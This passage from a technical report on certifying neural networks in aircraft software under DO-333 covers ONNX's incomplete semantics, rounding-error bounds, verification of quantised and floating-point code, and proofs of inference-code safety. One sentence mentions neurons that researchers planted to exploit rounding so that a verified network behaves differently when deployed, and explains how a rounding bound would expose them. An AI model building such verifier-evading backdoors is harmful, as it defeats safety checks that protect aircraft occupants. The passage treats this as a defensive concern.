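A network's operations have exact mathematical definitions, but the file that stores the network may not fully specify some of them. Gauffriau and colleagues give an example from max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. When the windows do not fit the image exactly, the software adds padding at the edges. The training framework Keras adds it on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch, another framework, adds it equally on opposite sides.

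The position of the padding can change the result of max pooling. Suppose a window two pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row of three pixels, 3, 9 and 4. With padding on the right, the windows hold (3, 9) and (4, padding), so the result is 9, 4. With padding on both sides, they hold (padding, 3) and (9, 4), so the result is 3, 9. A file that specified only "max pooling with padding" could describe either network, so a verifier might prove a property of one while the code generator implemented the other.

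Most verifiers read ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that the main training frameworks can export. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) state in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics, although the ONNX project publishes what it calls a normative specification of the format's semantics. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. For example, ONNX records the number format of each value but does not specify what happens when a result is too large for that format.

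The definitions also change. According to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), ONNX had gone through 18 sets of operators, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An applicant therefore has to record which operator set a proof refers to.

ONNX as a whole therefore does not meet DO-333's definition of a formal notation. An applicant with a plain ReLU network, which uses only a few simple operators, could still define those operators exactly, restrict the file to them, and submit the definitions with the proof.

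A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is trying to do this once for everybody by defining a profile of ONNX for safety-critical systems. It formed in 2024, and Roy and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had announced no release date. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and the French laboratories ONERA and CEA among the participants. Critical Software, also a member, describes two papers accepted in 2026, one on the meaning of single operators and one on how a graph of operators executes.

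Gauffriau and colleagues preferred a different format, NNEF, because its semantics were almost fully defined and people can read its text files. They had to add a formal account of the order in which instructions may run. Two years later, Pagetti and a group at Airbus Helicopters chose ONNX, mainly because many software tools support it. Despite this support, the group had to adjust the exported files before any code generator would accept them. One type of layer didn't work with any of the generators they considered, so they rebuilt the network that used it by hand in SCADE, a tool for developing critical software.

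Roy and colleagues developed version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the language for stating properties, without waiting for SONNX. They defined everything except the meaning of the network itself, and listed exactly what a model format must supply to define that meaning. A property must now also state its number type, so it is clear whether a claim concerns 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

### Subtracting the deviation from the margin

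The simplest way to carry a proof across is to prove slightly more than the requirement and spend the surplus on numerical differences. Suppose the cruise altitude network's output runs from 0 to 1, for 0 to 40,000 feet, and a verifier proves that it always stays at least 0.05 below the ceiling U. Let N̂ be the network as it runs on the aircraft. If its output differs from the model's by at most 0.01 for every input, then

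N̂(x) ≤ N(x) + 0.01 ≤ U − 0.05 + 0.01 = U − 0.04.

A margin of 0.04, or 1,600 feet, remains. If the proved margin is the gap between the scores of two advisories, both scores can shift by 0.01, which can leave only 0.03.

A deviation measured only on test inputs does not support this argument. Valot and colleagues measured deviation this way for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. They first worked out how much deviation each performance requirement allowed. For example, the average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. The strictest requirement left a margin of 0.008. They then compared versions of the network with the trained model on 4,288 test inputs.

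| Number format | Largest deviation observed | Within 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The measurement is enough for these requirements, because an average error over the test set depends only on the outputs for that set. A proof about the whole ODD needs a limit that holds everywhere in it, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of such a limit to future work. EASA's objective on the inference model's performance refers to the test set, but they doubt whether that is the right place to look for implementation errors. Engineers can compare two versions of a network without knowing the correct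 answers, so they could use any inputs.

For small networks, a standard result on rounding gives a sound limit. When a computer adds n products and a constant b, its total is wrong by at most about

(n + 1) · u · (|b| + |w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. Suppose each neuron has 50 inputs and the amounts in the bracket never total more than 5. Each neuron then adds an error of at most 51 × 2⁻²⁴ × 5, or about 0.000015. It also passes on errors from the layer before. If the absolute weights into a neuron total at most 3, those errors can at most triple, and a ReLU never enlarges them. After six layers, the deviation is at most

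0.000015 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) ≈ 0.0055,

which justifies the 0.01. The limit is pessimistic, since rounding errors largely cancel in practice. In 16-bit floating point, the same calculation gives about 45, which is useless.

This limit holds whatever order the computer adds in, so it applies to parallel hardware. It would also have exposed the neurons that Szász and colleagues planted, provided engineers used the value of u for the least precise format in the computer. Those neurons rely on huge numbers that cancel, and numbers that large raise the limit far above any margin.

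### Verifying the arithmetic that will run

The second way is to analyse the network in the arithmetic that the aircraft will use, so that there is no deviation left to subtract. Quantised networks help in one respect, because they calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. The network rounds only when it rescales a layer's results, and a verifier can treat each rounding error as an unknown number between −½ and ½. Szász and colleagues mention this kind of fixed-point arithmetic as a possible basis for verification that is sound in practice.

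The drawback is that every rounding widens the computed range. A verifier that instead models the rounding exactly must handle many small steps at each neuron, rather than the two straight pieces of a ReLU.

For floating-point networks, engineers can give the C code itself to a software verifier. This can reveal faults that are absent in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in 32-bit arithmetic where raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. A network built from such functions could fail a strict monotonicity requirement, like the one for bearing life, even after a verifier had proved that the network met it over the real numbers.

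The tools are not ready for this work. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Because roughly one verdict in five was wrong, an applicant would struggle to justify using them for this purpose under DO-333.

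### Proving the code equal to the model

The third way is to prove that the inference code computes what the model file specifies. Engineers can prove this one operator at a time and reuse the proofs for every network built from the same operators, whereas they must repeat the other two methods whenever the weights change.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a set of proofs that grew out of SONNX, demonstrates the method on a few operators. Each operator has an abstract mathematical definition and a concrete one that works on the arrays a C program would use. The researchers prove that the concrete version satisfies the abstract one, then extract C code from it automatically. The applicant would still need to show that the compiler preserves the proven properties. Critical Software suggests testing faster versions against the verified code, but those tests would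 not extend the proof to the faster versions.

Code that rounds cannot equal a model defined over the real numbers. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of description: the mathematics alone, the number format, the exact order of every operation, and the assignment of operations to hardware. Code can match the model bit for bit only if the model is described down to the fourth level. A verifier's proof usually concerns the first, so the applicant still has to account for the difference, either by subtracting a deviation or by using a verifier that follows the specified order of operations.

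For a small ReLU network in 32-bit arithmetic, the most practical approach today is probably to prove that the code performs the specified operations and to calculate a limit on their rounding errors. An applicant who quantises the network heavily will have to analyse the quantised version directly.

### Credit for the inference code itself

Some proofs about a neural network need no new interpretation of DO-333, because they concern the inference code as ordinary software. The clearest case is a proof that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, using a variable before setting it, or producing a number too large to store. AdaCore maps this kind of analysis to objective 6 in Table FM.A-5, which covers the accuracy and consistency of source code and applies at levels A, B and C.

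Inference code is unusually well suited to such proofs because its arrays have fixed sizes and its loops run a fixed number of times. If a layer has 50 neurons with 50 inputs each, the code reads weight number 50i + j, with i and j between 0 and 49. The largest index is 2,499, so every read stays inside the array of 2,500 weights. In a student project at HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, a tool proved all 325 conditions needed for memory safety in a C implementation built from nine ONNX operators, taking less than a second per condition on average.

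Overflow depends on the size of the numbers. For floating-point code, a crude bound is enough, because the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ and a range that is a thousand times too wide rarely matters. Quantised code needs more attention, because a sum of 50 products of 8-bit integers can reach 50 × 128 × 128 = 819,200, which fits in 32 bits but not in 16. The rounding limit above assumes that nothing overflows, so proving this also supports the argument about the network's behaviour.

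An applicant can also get ordinary credit for a proof that the source code follows the model description. The tools Airbus used to analyze the running time and memory use of object code should work on a network compiled for a single conventional processor, since the fixed loops make the worst case easy to find.

DO-333 covers only software. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that a network may be split between a processor and a programmable chip, in which case the chip's design follows DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware. If an applicant moves the multiplications onto such a chip for speed, DO-333 no longer covers much of the inference code.
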